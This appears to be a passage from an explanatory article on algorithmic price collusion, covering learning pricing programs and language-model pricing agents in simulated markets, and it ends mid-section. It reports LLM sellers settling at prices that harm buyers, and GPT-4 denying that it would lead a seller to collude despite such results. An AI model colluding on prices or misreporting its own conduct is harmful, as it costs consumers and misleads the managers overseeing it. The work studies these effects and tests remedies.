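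Baek and colleagues show that prices can become correlated even if the sellers' initial trials are independent. Suppose both sellers in the duopoly make ten independent trials around 1.80, typically 0.05 above or below it, and demand has no noise. If the trials turn out to be uncorrelated, both sellers estimate the correct slope of −1 and cut their prices to 1.61. But they make this cut at the same time, and it is much larger than any price change in the trials. Adding this one round to the records changes the estimated slope to −0.77, and both sellers raise their prices to 1.82.

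Baek and colleagues consider two sellers who start with very small trials around the same price and then price by their estimates for a long time. They prove that prices end up where they started if the starting price is between the competitive and monopoly prices, and at the monopoly price if it is below or above both. Sellers who start at 1.40 in the duopoly first raise their prices together, which makes demand look less sensitive to price, so they keep raising them until they reach the monopoly price of 2.083.

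Larger trials keep prices closer to the competitive level because more of each seller's price variation is independent of the rival's. Starting prices also matter. With two sellers, prices provably end up too high when both sellers' average starting prices are on the same side of the competitive price and fairly close together, which covers at least a quarter of all possible pairs. Baek and colleagues also found high prices in simulations calibrated to Greater Boston's apartment rental market, with many different products and a realistic number of rounds.

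### Whether a seller should model its rival

In Baek and colleagues' model, sellers stop making random trials once they start using their estimates. Wu and Zeevi ask what happens when sellers continue the trials, and whether a seller does better by including its rival's price in its demand model. They call sellers who include it "informed" and those who leave it out "oblivious". In each round, every seller updates its estimates, calculates the best price and adds a small random amount to it.

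The usual advice for a monopolist is to shrink these random amounts over time, so that total exploration grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Wu and Zeevi simulated two oblivious sellers in the duopoly who followed this advice. The typical random amount fell from about 0.13 at the start to 0.016 after 10,000 rounds. Prices ended near the competitive level in one run, near the monopoly level in another, and in between in a third.

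If the random amounts shrink too fast, noise in demand can permanently distort a seller's estimates. Shrinking them more slowly lets the noise average out, but the sellers' prices may stay correlated. The long-run outcome then depends on four unknowns: two average prices and two measures of how each seller's price moved with the other's. The sellers' estimates supply only two equations, so a continuum of resting points is possible, including every price between 1.5625 and 2.083. Chance events along the way determine which one the sellers reach.

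In longer simulations of 80,000 rounds, most pairs of sellers with the same exploration schedule ended up with similar prices above the competitive level. When one seller explored much more, prices clustered around the competitive level. By the end of those runs, that seller's random amounts were typically about 0.18, while the other's were about 0.003. Wu and Zeevi conclude that high prices depend on both sellers exploring similarly, which they consider unlikely without explicit coordination. This may be too optimistic, since two sellers using the same software with its default settings would also explore in the same way.

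The seller who explores more has an advantage. Its rival's price varies little compared with its own, so it estimates the slope correctly and learns its best response. The other seller's price changes are small compared with its rival's, so even a slight correlation between the two can bias its estimate badly, and it generally keeps losing profit in every round. Each oblivious seller therefore has a reason to explore more than its rival, and Wu and Zeevi argue that this leads both to keep making random trials of a constant size.

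Those trials bring average prices to the competitive level, but in the duopoly they reduce a seller's expected profit by the variance of its random price changes. If the typical change is 0.22, the loss is about 0.05 per round, or 2% of the competitive profit. An informed seller can avoid this permanent loss because its model includes the rival's price, which lets it reduce its trials over time and still learn the true demand. It predicts the rival's next price from the average of past prices and, in the long run, earns the competitive profit.

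Wu and Zeevi treat the choice between the two model types as a game. For trials of this size, their formula gives the following long-run profit gains in the duopoly, with the seller's gain first and the rival's second.

| | Rival oblivious | Rival informed |
|---|---|---|
| Seller oblivious | −0.31, −0.31 | −0.31, 0 |
| Seller informed | 0, −0.31 | 0, 0 |

Being informed is better whatever the rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both sellers to be informed and charge competitive prices.

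The top left cell, however, applies to two oblivious sellers who have already been driven to explore constantly. Two who explored little and settled at 1.786 would each have a profit gain of 0.67, more than in any cell of the table. The table therefore shows that oblivious sellers will not stay at high prices if they react to each other's exploration as Wu and Zeevi expect, but it does not rule out that they could benefit from being oblivious.

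An informed seller can gain more than the table shows if it perfectly predicts its rival's next price, including random changes. The oblivious seller's records then reflect the informed seller's best response to each price the oblivious seller charges. From these records, the oblivious seller estimates demand as 3 − 0.92 × own price and charges 1.630, the Stackelberg leader's price, without knowing that it has a follower. The informed seller gains 0.26 in profit, as the follower would. Wu and Zeevi treat this as an upper limit because nobody can see a rival's random price changes in advance.

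### Learning only from the price charged

Other programs keep a separate value for each price, as Q-learning does, instead of estimating a demand curve. Many update only the value of the price they have just charged. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) compared such programs with ones that also calculate what every other price would have earned.

In the main example, two sellers offer identical products that cost 2 to supply. Buyers demand one unit in total at any price up to 10, and the cheaper seller makes the sale. The programs are set to maximize only current profit and always charge the price with the highest value. In 100 simulations, programs that updated every value all settled at 2.13, a competitive price, after about 105 rounds. Programs that updated only the value of the price charged settled at a median price of 8.34, and never below 5.06.

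Two sellers who both charge 8.34 share the market and earn 3.17 each. Either could earn 6.24 by cutting its price to 8.24. But its program may have tried 8.24 when the rival was charging less, earned nothing and given that price a low value. The program updates that value only if it charges 8.24 again. All values start above the highest possible profit, so the program tries many prices at first, but it stops trying others once it finds a price that earns more than the values it has recorded for them.

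Adding sellers helps because they are then less likely to all settle on the same high price. These figures come from a larger set of 1,000 simulations for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Median price, updating only the price charged | Share ending above the competitive level | Median price, updating all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.39 | 100% | 2.13 |
| 3 | 2.84 | 71.5% | 2.13 |
| 4 | 2.13 | 19.9% | 2.13 |
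| 5 | 2.03 | 12.1% | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.03 | 0.1% | 2.03 |

Random trials helped less than one might expect. With two sellers and 10,000 rounds of exploration, the median price was 4.15 even when the programs chose 40% of their prices at random by the end. The programs without memory in Calvano and colleagues' study earned little more than the competitive profit, probably because they explored for much longer.

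The programs worked better when they were told that a seller would sell at least as much at a lower price. If a program sells a unit at 5, it would have sold at least one at 4, so it can raise its estimated value of charging 4 if that estimate is too low. It can also lower its estimated value of charging a higher price if reaching that value would require more sales than it actually made. With this rule, all prices ended between 2.03 and 3.84, although the programs did not know their rivals' prices or the exact demand. Asker and colleagues point out that even a simple shopkeeper reasons this way, so programs that learn only from the price charged may be a poor model of real pricing software.

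Updating every value is not enough to prevent high prices when programs remember past prices and count future profit. With a discount factor of 0.95, the median price was 6.25 for programs that updated every value and 10 for those that updated only the value of the price they charged. The programs that updated every value could calculate what another price would have earned in the current round, but not how the rival would have reacted later. Some of these high prices may therefore persist because the programs have learned to punish price cuts, as in Calvano and colleagues' experiment.

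### Mistakes that programs make together

Rarely updated values can also link two programs that experiment independently. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this link spontaneous coupling.

Suppose both sellers in the two-price market described earlier use ε-greedy Q-learning without memory of past prices, and both charge the high price, earning 0.3375 each. In an occasional random trial, one program finds that the low price earns 0.3679, so it switches. The rival's profit falls to 0.1180, and it soon switches too. Both now earn 0.2229, so their estimates of the low price's value fall. Meanwhile, they rarely try the high price, so their estimates of its value stay close to what it earned when both charged it. Once their estimates for the low price have fallen far enough, both programs return to the high price. Prices can keep alternating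 this way, with long periods at the high price.

This happens because each program updates the value of the price it charges much faster than the value of the other price. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that programs that update all values at the same speed learn not to use dominated actions, such as the high price here. A platform can help by giving sellers enough feedback to work out what other prices would have earned.

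Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, look at how often the rival happens to charge the same price, which they call synchronicity. In the two-price market, suppose that whichever price a seller charges, the rival charges the same one in a share *s* of those rounds. The high price then earns 0.1180 + 0.2195*s* on average, and the low price earns 0.3679 − 0.1450*s*. The high price looks better if *s* is above about 0.69, even though the low price would earn more in every round.

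The outcome depends on how much randomness the algorithms use:

- **Deterministic algorithms** always end up charging the high price if both sellers use the same one. UCB is an example, and adding a little randomness to how it breaks ties may not prevent this.
- **Algorithms whose randomness fades away** sometimes end up at the high price, depending on chance events during learning.
- **Algorithms that keep experimenting at random** never charge the high price together in the long run. This class includes ε-greedy algorithms with a constant rate of experimentation.

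The last result seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose ε-greedy programs also keep experimenting. This is probably because the programs in Douglas and colleagues' study weight all past profits equally, while Q-learning gives more weight to recent ones. With equal weights, a short period in which both sellers charge the low price barely changes a program's estimate of that price's value once its record is long.

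In a stable market with no rival, a seller would want its program to stop experimenting eventually, because random prices cost money. Such a seller would therefore not choose the algorithms that reliably lead to competitive prices. *Collusion by mistake*, the title of a 2024 paper by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, describes the high prices in all these examples well.

### Whether sellers would correct the mistake

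The mistakes are expensive, so sellers have a reason to find them. In Hansen and colleagues' simulations with the least noise, each seller earned only 81% of what it could have earned against its rival's prices. In Asker and colleagues' example, a seller at the median price could have nearly doubled its profit by undercutting. But sellers would not see the problem in their own records, because a seller at one of the resting points correctly predicts its sales at the price it charges and earns more than it would in a competitive market.

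A seller that charges 2.083 in the duopoly could discover its mistake by charging 1.667 in randomly chosen rounds, where its profit would be 7% higher. It could also start recording its rival's prices. Hansen and colleagues cite an estimate that only 2.4% of sellers of best-selling products on Amazon used algorithms that took competitors' prices into account. That estimate is about a decade old and does not show how many of the others used learning algorithms, but it suggests that ignoring rivals was common.

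Correcting the mistake may not pay in the long run, however. Suppose the seller switches to a price of 1.667 and the rival's program eventually adjusts, so that both end up at the competitive price. The seller earns 2.778 per round until the rival adjusts and 2.441 afterwards, compared with 2.604 if it doesn't switch. At an interest rate of 5% a year, switching is worthwhile only if the rival takes more than about 13 years to adjust. Hansen and colleagues note that sellers may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified".

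A seller that keeps a faulty program for this reason is no longer making a mistake, but it must trust its rival not to fix its own program first. If it expects the rival to do so anyway, it gains nothing by waiting.

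## Language models as price setters

The pricing programs described so far learn about a market by updating numbers with a fixed rule. Sellers can now also let a large language model set prices. Such a model is trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) mention two early cases. Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small shop, and Delta Air Lines announced that it uses generative AI for some domestic fares.

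### How a language model sets a price

In most of the experiments below, the model receives a message each period with a goal, the cost per unit, a table of recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. It replies with a price and new notes. It gets no demand formula, payoff table or training in the market.

The notes matter because the model carries nothing else over from one period to the next. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested the notes' effect with a single seller run by OpenAI's GPT-4. The seller settled on the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it could read its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them.

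A regret guarantee is a theorem about a particular update rule, such as exponential weights. A language model's parameters stay the same throughout the game and only the text it receives changes, so there is no known update rule to prove such a theorem about. Researchers therefore can't bound its regret in advance, although they can calculate it after a game. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) built a simple formula that closely mimics one of their language-model sellers, and it is not a no-regret algorithm.

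The results on Q-learning do not carry over to language models. Q-learning programs reached high prices after hundreds of thousands of trials in one particular market. A language model's training text probably included material on oligopoly and price wars, and the experiments with language models last only a few hundred periods. Three hundred periods take about two days if prices change every ten minutes, or about twelve days if they change hourly, so the objection that learning takes too long mostly does not apply.

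Language models can also do well against slower learning algorithms. In a market with identical products, a language-model seller tested by Bichler and colleagues competed separately against Exp3, UCB and two other learning algorithms for 2,000 periods. It earned 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit in each pairing, mainly by undercutting its rival while the rival was still exploring. But a fast no-regret algorithm that used its rival's prices earned 71% of the combined profit against a differently configured language model.

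### The effect of one sentence

Fish and colleagues first circulated their study in January 2024 and last revised it in August 2026. It uses the same two-seller market as Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning experiment, with a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that found the monopoly price when it had no competitor.

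The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of 300 periods each. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit and to explore different strategies. The first also told the model not to do anything to "undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentioned collusion or retaliation, and the two sellers could communicate only through their prices.

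Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. With the second, they averaged 1.689 over the last 50 periods, and the profit gain was about 55%. With the first, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. Only the second prompt stated that lower prices sell more, but when Fish and colleagues asked about this, models with either prompt answered correctly in all 20 trials.

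GPT-4 is now mainly of historical interest. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using only the first prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain was about 43%. If both sellers had charged 1.79 in every period, the profit gain would have been 89%. Prices must therefore have varied considerably between runs or sellers, and some were probably above the monopoly price.

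Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested both prompts on another newer model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second. The wording therefore still affected prices, but the second prompt no longer led to high prices, and the average price with it was slightly below the competitive level.

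### Do the models fear price wars?

Fish and colleagues also examined the plans that GPT-4 wrote. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war. Nearly all of these were about avoiding one, and they were more common with the first prompt.

A model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the plans a model writes affect the prices it sets. They reset finished runs to an early period, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set the next price. Prices were 0.039 higher on average than in the original runs. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. This is good evidence that such plans influence prices, but the effect is small. By comparison, the average price under the second prompt was 0.216 above the competitive price.

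It is also less clear that the models punish price cuts. When one seller changed its price, the other tended to follow in the next period, by about 10% of the change with the first prompt and 2% with the second. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, but in this market a seller that simply charged its best response would follow about 40% of a rival's price change. Forcing one seller to cut its price, as in the Q-learning experiments, would be a more direct test.

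Telling a model to be less patient has mixed effects. When the second prompt included a statement that earlier profit is preferable to later profit, GPT-4's average price was practically unchanged, at 1.685, and its plans more often mentioned avoiding price wars. Keppo and colleagues used a smaller DeepSeek model and gave each seller an explicit discount factor. Two sellers with a factor of 0.95 settled at a price of 1.80, two with a factor of zero settled at the competitive price of 1.47, and a pair with one of each settled at about 1.62.

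### Markets with different models

Competing sellers may well buy software built on different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this in a market with four sellers and the same type of demand as before, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee used each provider's cheapest model, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model.

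Lee ran 11 combinations of sellers 20 times each, for 200 periods per run. The sellers could see each other's past prices but could not communicate, and the prompt did not mention undercutting or coordination. The figures below are averages over the last 50 periods. Consumer surplus is on a scale where 1 is the competitive outcome and 0 is the monopoly outcome, so a negative figure means buyers did worse than under a monopoly. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

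| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Profit gain by model | Consumer surplus | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | | −0.19 | 19 |
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | | 0.21 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | | 0.76 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | | −0.11 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.88, 0.95 | −0.01 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.59, 0.87 | 0.32 | 14 |
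| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.27, 0.39 | 0.69 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.52, 0.17 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.25, −0.32 | 0.85 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | −0.48, 0.26 | 0.91 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | Gemini 0.09, Claude 0.16, GPT −0.29, DeepSeek 0.12 | 0.94 | 5 |

In 14 of the 20 runs, the four GPT sellers' prices drifted well above the monopoly level, so both buyers and sellers lost. The sellers' negative profit gain is therefore not evidence that they competed.

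Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that is not statistically significant. Markets that combined Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek had higher profits than the average of the two corresponding single-model markets, while those that combined Claude with DeepSeek or GPT had lower profits. None of these differences is significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The strongest evidence that mixing lowers profits comes from the market with one of each model, where profits were close to competitive.

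Opening prices explain much of the pattern. Gemini started at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models mostly stopped changing them. A market with two Gemini sellers therefore tended to settle at a higher price.

Buyers bear most of the cost of these high prices, but sellers who keep prices high also lose profit to those who charge slightly less. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. DeepSeek's profit gain was 0.87, compared with 0.24 in a market with only DeepSeek sellers, while Gemini's was 0.59. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order in the market with one seller of each model, except that Claude earned more than DeepSeek. A rule that held the seller with the highest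 price liable could therefore target the one that gained least.

Some of the outcomes Lee calls collusion look more like mistakes. In four runs, all four Gemini sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. Under Lee's demand formula, any one of them could have earned about 16 times as much in a single period by cutting its price to 1.80. The models' notes nevertheless described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

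The models also showed little sign of punishing undercutting once prices had settled. After period 30, Gemini sellers newly undercut by a rival lowered their own prices in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. Many of these undercuts were probably only a cent or two, so larger ones might have provoked a stronger reaction. Still, the low response rates suggest that prices stayed high because the models had stopped looking for better ones.

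### Competitive prices and possible remedies

The information a model receives can matter as much as its instructions. Bichler and colleagues had two sellers, both run by Gemini 3 Flash, compete with identical products. When the models received every past price, including the rival's, and chose a new price each period, buyers kept 15% of the total surplus. In another version, each model received only a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 periods, chose a set of probabilities for drawing its prices. Buyers kept 95% of the surplus in that version.

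Bichler and colleagues tested each change separately in the two-seller market that Fish and colleagues used. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history each cut the excess over the competitive price by roughly half. Keppo and colleagues also found lower prices, 1.58 instead of 1.80, when only one of two sellers could see its rival's past prices.

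Hiding prices does not reliably keep them low, though. In one of Bichler and colleagues' markets with differently configured language models, a seller that could not see its rival's prices learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, because the rival kept returning to them. The market price averaged 0.26, against a cost of 0.10 and a monopoly price of 0.36. Each of these mixed markets was run only once.

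Adding sellers brings prices closer to the competitive level, but by less than Keppo and colleagues report. They put prices with five sellers only 3% above the competitive level, but their benchmark is always 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. Their demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.31 with five sellers, so the observed price of 1.51 was about 15% above the competitive level.

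Garra tested three interventions, with seven runs for each prompt. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second deducted expected damages from a seller's profit when prices stayed above the competitive level, without telling the models why. The third added a seller that priced at random around the original competitive price.

| Intervention | Price with first prompt | Price with second prompt | Competitive price |
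|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 1.473 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 1.473 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 1.432 | 1.473 |
| Random entrant | 1.325 | 1.290 | 1.38 |

Damages worked better than the warning with the first prompt, but the formula used the competitive and monopoly prices, which a real regulator would have to estimate. Other evidence on instructions is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. But Lee reports that in *Institutional AI* (2026), where pairs of language models chose quantities instead of prices, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did.

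### What the simulations leave out

Demand in these experiments follows a fixed formula. Fish and colleagues added small random changes to it and found similar results. But real sellers also face seasons, changing costs and new products. A model that stops adjusting its price after 30 periods would probably do much worse in such a market, and its owner would have a reason to replace it or change its prompt.

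The number of sellers is also fixed, whereas high profits normally attract competitors. Garra's random entrant is a poor substitute for a firm that enters to make money. Each simulated seller has only one product. A shop with thousands might find it too expensive to ask a model for every price in every period, so it might use summaries and less frequent updates instead. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, that arrangement led to lower prices.

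Managers would probably correct some mistakes sooner than others. A Gemini seller stuck at 3.00 served less than 2% of potential customers, compared with 25% at the competitive price, which a manager would soon notice. A manager whose software charged 2.05 and earned two and a half times the competitive profit would have much less reason to intervene. Asking the model is not a reliable check either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, its answer was no.

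The instructions may be the biggest gap between the experiments and real firms' use of these models. The experiments mostly tell models to maximise long-run profit, while a real firm might also want to clear stock, match a particular competitor or keep regular customers. In Garra's experiment, changing only the last part of the prompt lowered the average price from 1.73, well above the competitive level, to 1.40, below it. Without knowing what firms write in their prompts, it is unclear which of these prices is closer to what their customers would pay.

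## When prices cycle or never settle

The four GPT sellers in Lee's experiment charged 2.62 on average, but their prices had not settled in any of the 20 runs. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a customer would have paid in a given period. A steady price, a regular cycle and occasional jumps can all produce the same average, so the average alone doesn't show whether prices settled.

### Averages that converge while prices do not

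Researchers use "convergence" in two senses. Play converges if sellers eventually stop changing their prices, apart from random trials. The time average converges if the share of rounds in which a seller charges each price stabilizes, which can happen while prices keep swinging.

Suppose a large shop and a small shop each hold a weekly sale on Monday or Friday. The large shop earns 1 if they choose the same day, and the small shop earns 1 if they choose different days. In the only Nash equilibrium, each picks a day at random with equal probability. Now suppose each shop starts with Monday, then always picks the day that would have earned it more so far, repeating its last choice if there is a tie.

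| Weeks | Large shop's choice | Share of Mondays so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Monday | 100% |
| 4–13 | Friday | 23% |
| 14–31 | Monday | 68% |
| 32–57 | Friday | 37% |
| 58–91 | Monday | 60% |

The share of Mondays approaches one half, as in the equilibrium, but each run of the same day is longer than the one before. After about 9,900 weeks, the share is within roughly one percentage point of one half, and the shop has just chosen the same day 394 times in a row. Anyone watching could predict the shop's next choice almost every time, whereas an equilibrium player would be unpredictable.

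Regret guarantees also apply only to the whole record of play, which approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. *No-regret Learning in Cournot Games* (2019) points out that this notion of equilibrium is loose because it can include actions that are plainly bad for the players.

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) cites work by Hart and Mas-Colell and by Milionis and colleagues showing that in some games, no "uncoupled" learning rule, one that ignores the other players' payoffs, is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. It also cites a 2018 study by Sanders and colleagues in which learning in randomly generated games led to cycles or chaos. In chaotic play, a tiny difference at the start eventually leads to a completely different path. Pricing games are not random, however, and some have a structure that makes them much easier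 to learn.

### Why many pricing algorithms do settle

In the duopoly, a seller's best response is 1.25 + 0.2 × the rival's price. If no seller charges more than 2.50, the best response is always between 1.25 and 1.75, so a sensible seller stays within that range. If the rival does too, the best response is between 1.50 and 1.60. Repeating this reasoning narrows the range to 1.55–1.57, then to 1.560–1.564. The prices that remain after every step are called rationalizable, and here the only one is the competitive price, 1.5625.

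Bichler and colleagues prove that mean-based algorithms follow the same path without reasoning about the rival. A price of 1.00 earns at least 0.0625 less per round than 1.25, whatever the rival charges, so its total earnings fall further behind until the algorithm practically stops using it. With a horizon of 10,000 rounds and γ = 0.01, this takes at most 1,600 rounds. Once both sellers have abandoned the extreme prices, other prices start to fall behind, and the process repeats.

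The theorem applies to identical sellers who choose from a finite list of prices, with either linear demand or identical products. In these markets the actual prices converge with probability 1 to the Nash equilibrium or close to it. The theorem describes the long run, as does the result Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved for two mean-based learners. New records can take a long time to outweigh old ones.

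In experiments with four common algorithms, prices converged to the Nash equilibrium with three of them, Exp3, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible profit for each price from its current beliefs and charges the price with the highest draw. Only UCB kept prices high, and only when all sellers used the same version of it. The reason, which Hansen and colleagues had already found, is that identical UCB programs try the same prices at the same time. When Bichler and colleagues mixed UCB with other algorithms, prices quickly became competitive. With more than three UCB sellers, prices were much closer to the equilibrium.

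The risk thus depends partly on how many sellers run the same software. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites a count of more than 130 companies offering 185 pricing algorithms in 2021. This variety makes competitors less likely to choose the same software by chance, although a popular vendor could still supply several of them.

The paper concludes that fears of widespread algorithmic collusion may be exaggerated, which is reasonable for programs that learn only from their own profits. The paper also suggests that if collusion does not arise in this simple market, it is unlikely to arise in more complex ones. This is less convincing, because most of the algorithms tested here cannot remember the rival's last price, and that memory was the main reason Calvano and colleagues' programs charged high prices.

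### No-regret play with high prices

No-regret learning does not guarantee competitive prices. Nadav and Piliouras (2010), in *No regret learning in oligopolies*, found that no-regret play leads to the Nash equilibrium when firms choose quantities, but can sustain a wide range of profits when they choose prices for identical products.

Suppose costs are zero and buyers demand one unit in total at any price up to 1. In every round, both sellers charge the same price, drawn from the distribution that an optimiser used earlier against a learner. The price averages 0.736 and the sellers split the market, so each earns an average of 0.368 per round. No fixed price earns more than that against this distribution, so neither seller has any regret. But by always charging slightly less than the drawn price, a seller would have won every sale and earned nearly 0.736, so each has a swap regret of about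 0.368 per round. Learners without swap regret could not keep charging these prices. *Beating the Best Nash without Regret* (2011) notes that a duopoly of this kind has only one correlated equilibrium, in which both sellers make zero profit.

Mean-based algorithms would not sustain this pattern either. Always charging 1 would have earned a seller only 0.184 per round, so the algorithms would soon start abandoning the highest prices. To sustain the pattern, someone would have to design the two programs to follow a common sequence of prices and to switch to ordinary learning if the results were disappointing. The existence of such programs shows that the no-regret standard is weak, but not that typical no-regret programs raise prices.

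Two recent papers look for a better standard. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* finds that high prices can persist between two firms that compare their results only with those of a single fixed price, and that the outcome depends strongly on the type of learning guarantee. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that no-regret learning can keep both sellers' prices above any target price. Its title indicates that it instead requires learners to avoid dominated actions.

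In the duopoly with differentiated products, however, having no regret is enough to make prices settle at the Nash equilibrium. Compared with always charging its average price, a seller that varies its price loses profit equal to the variance of its price minus 0.4 times the covariance with its rival's price. Since the covariance cannot exceed the average of the two variances, the sellers together lose at least 60% of their combined variance. If their regret vanishes, the variation in their prices must vanish too, and the only pair of constant prices without regret is the Nash equilibrium. A small difference between products can therefore matter more for stability than the choice of no-regret algorithm.

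### Edgeworth cycles

Prices can also cycle when nobody is learning. Suppose two sellers of identical products take turns setting a price, with the same demand and costs as before. A seller whose rival charges 0.60 can win the whole market by charging 0.50, and the rival replies with 0.40. Once the price reaches 0.10, neither seller gains from another cut. Each would like the other to raise its price first, because whoever goes up to 1 sells nothing until its next turn, and the other can charge 0.90. Eventually one of them raises its price to 1, and the undercutting starts again.

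Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth. Buyers pay 0.46 on average over the ten-turn cycle if the stalemate at the lowest price ends at the first opportunity, and 0.28 if it lasts ten turns longer. Both averages are well above the competitive level, even though the sellers spend most of their time undercutting each other.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1988 that such a cycle can be an equilibrium in which each seller responds only to the other's current price. They considered their model a theory of tacit collusion, but the term is debatable because the sellers do not punish each other for past behaviour. Researchers have reported similar cycles in petrol prices in many countries and in auctions for search advertising. Averaging prices by week tends to obscure these cycles.

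Klein's Q-learning programs, which also took turns, often produced cycles of this shape. In a 2024 model by Leisten, of the US Federal Trade Commission, managers sometimes override their pricing algorithms, which can also lead to Edgeworth cycles.

### Sudden joint price rises

An Edgeworth cycle begins when one seller raises its price alone. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, Cho and Williams (2024) describe a market where both sellers raise their prices at almost the same time, although they experiment independently and care only about current profit.

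Each seller knows the demand formula and sees the rival's past prices, but does not know how the rival sets them. It uses two models. The constant model predicts that the rival will charge its past average. The reaction model predicts

rival's price = *a* + *b* × own price,

with *a* and *b* estimated by least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data. Each round then has three steps:

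1. The seller calculates the most profitable price under each model.
2. It charges a weighted average of the two, plus a small random amount.
3. It observes the rival's price, updates both models, and shifts weight towards the one whose recommended prices would have earned more on average.

In the duopoly used here, a seller using the reaction model charges (2.5 + 0.4*a*)/(2 − 0.8*b*). If it expects the rival to charge 1.5625 and not react (*a* = 1.5625, *b* = 0), it also charges 1.5625. If it thinks the rival matches its price exactly (*a* = 0, *b* = 1), it charges 2.083, the monopoly price. If both sellers believe this, each predicts the other's price correctly and has no immediate reason to doubt its model.

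The sellers' random price changes are independent, so in the long run each should find that *b* is zero. Cho and Williams prove that this happens with probability 1 if every past round counts equally, and that average profits then converge to the competitive level. In their simulations, they instead gave each new round a weight of 1%, so that old data gradually lost influence. With a competitive price of 0.77 and a monopoly price of 1.67, prices stayed near the competitive level for long periods, then rose almost to the monopoly level within a few rounds. They remained there for a while before the sellers cut them again.

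Prices start to rise when the random changes move both sellers' prices in the same direction several times. Each seller's estimate of *b* goes up, so the seller expects its rival to follow a price increase and raises its own price. Because both sellers raise their prices, the new data seem to confirm this expectation.

Suppose the duopoly's sellers have 100 rounds of uncorrelated price data around 1.5625, with typical random changes of 0.05. Both then charge about 0.15 more for ten rounds. If they weight all 110 rounds equally, each estimates *b* at 0.43, and the reaction model recommends 1.725. This is above the 1.7125 they have just been charging, so prices keep rising. If the typical random change is 0.10, the estimate is only 0.16 and the recommended price is 1.62, so the rise fades. Smaller random changes make the competitive price less stable because a modest joint rise then has a large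 effect on the estimate.

Near the monopoly price, the sellers' intended prices stop rising and the independent random changes become visible again. The estimates of *b* fall. One seller makes a large cut, the other keeps its price high for a while and then undercuts it, and both gradually return to the competitive price. Neither seller has punished the other, though to an outsider this looks like a cartel breaking down in a price war.

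The sellers also come to rely on the model that causes these episodes. The table gives a seller's average profit in the simulations.

| Seller's model | Rival uses constant model | Rival uses reaction model |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5913 | 0.5909 |
| Reaction | 0.5911 | 0.6796 |

A firm that uses the reaction model loses almost nothing if its rival does not use it and earns 15% more if the rival does. The model is the better choice if the chance that the rival uses it is above about 0.2%. When both firms use it, their profit gain averages about 36%, even though prices are competitive much of the time.

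### Why the rare path leads upwards

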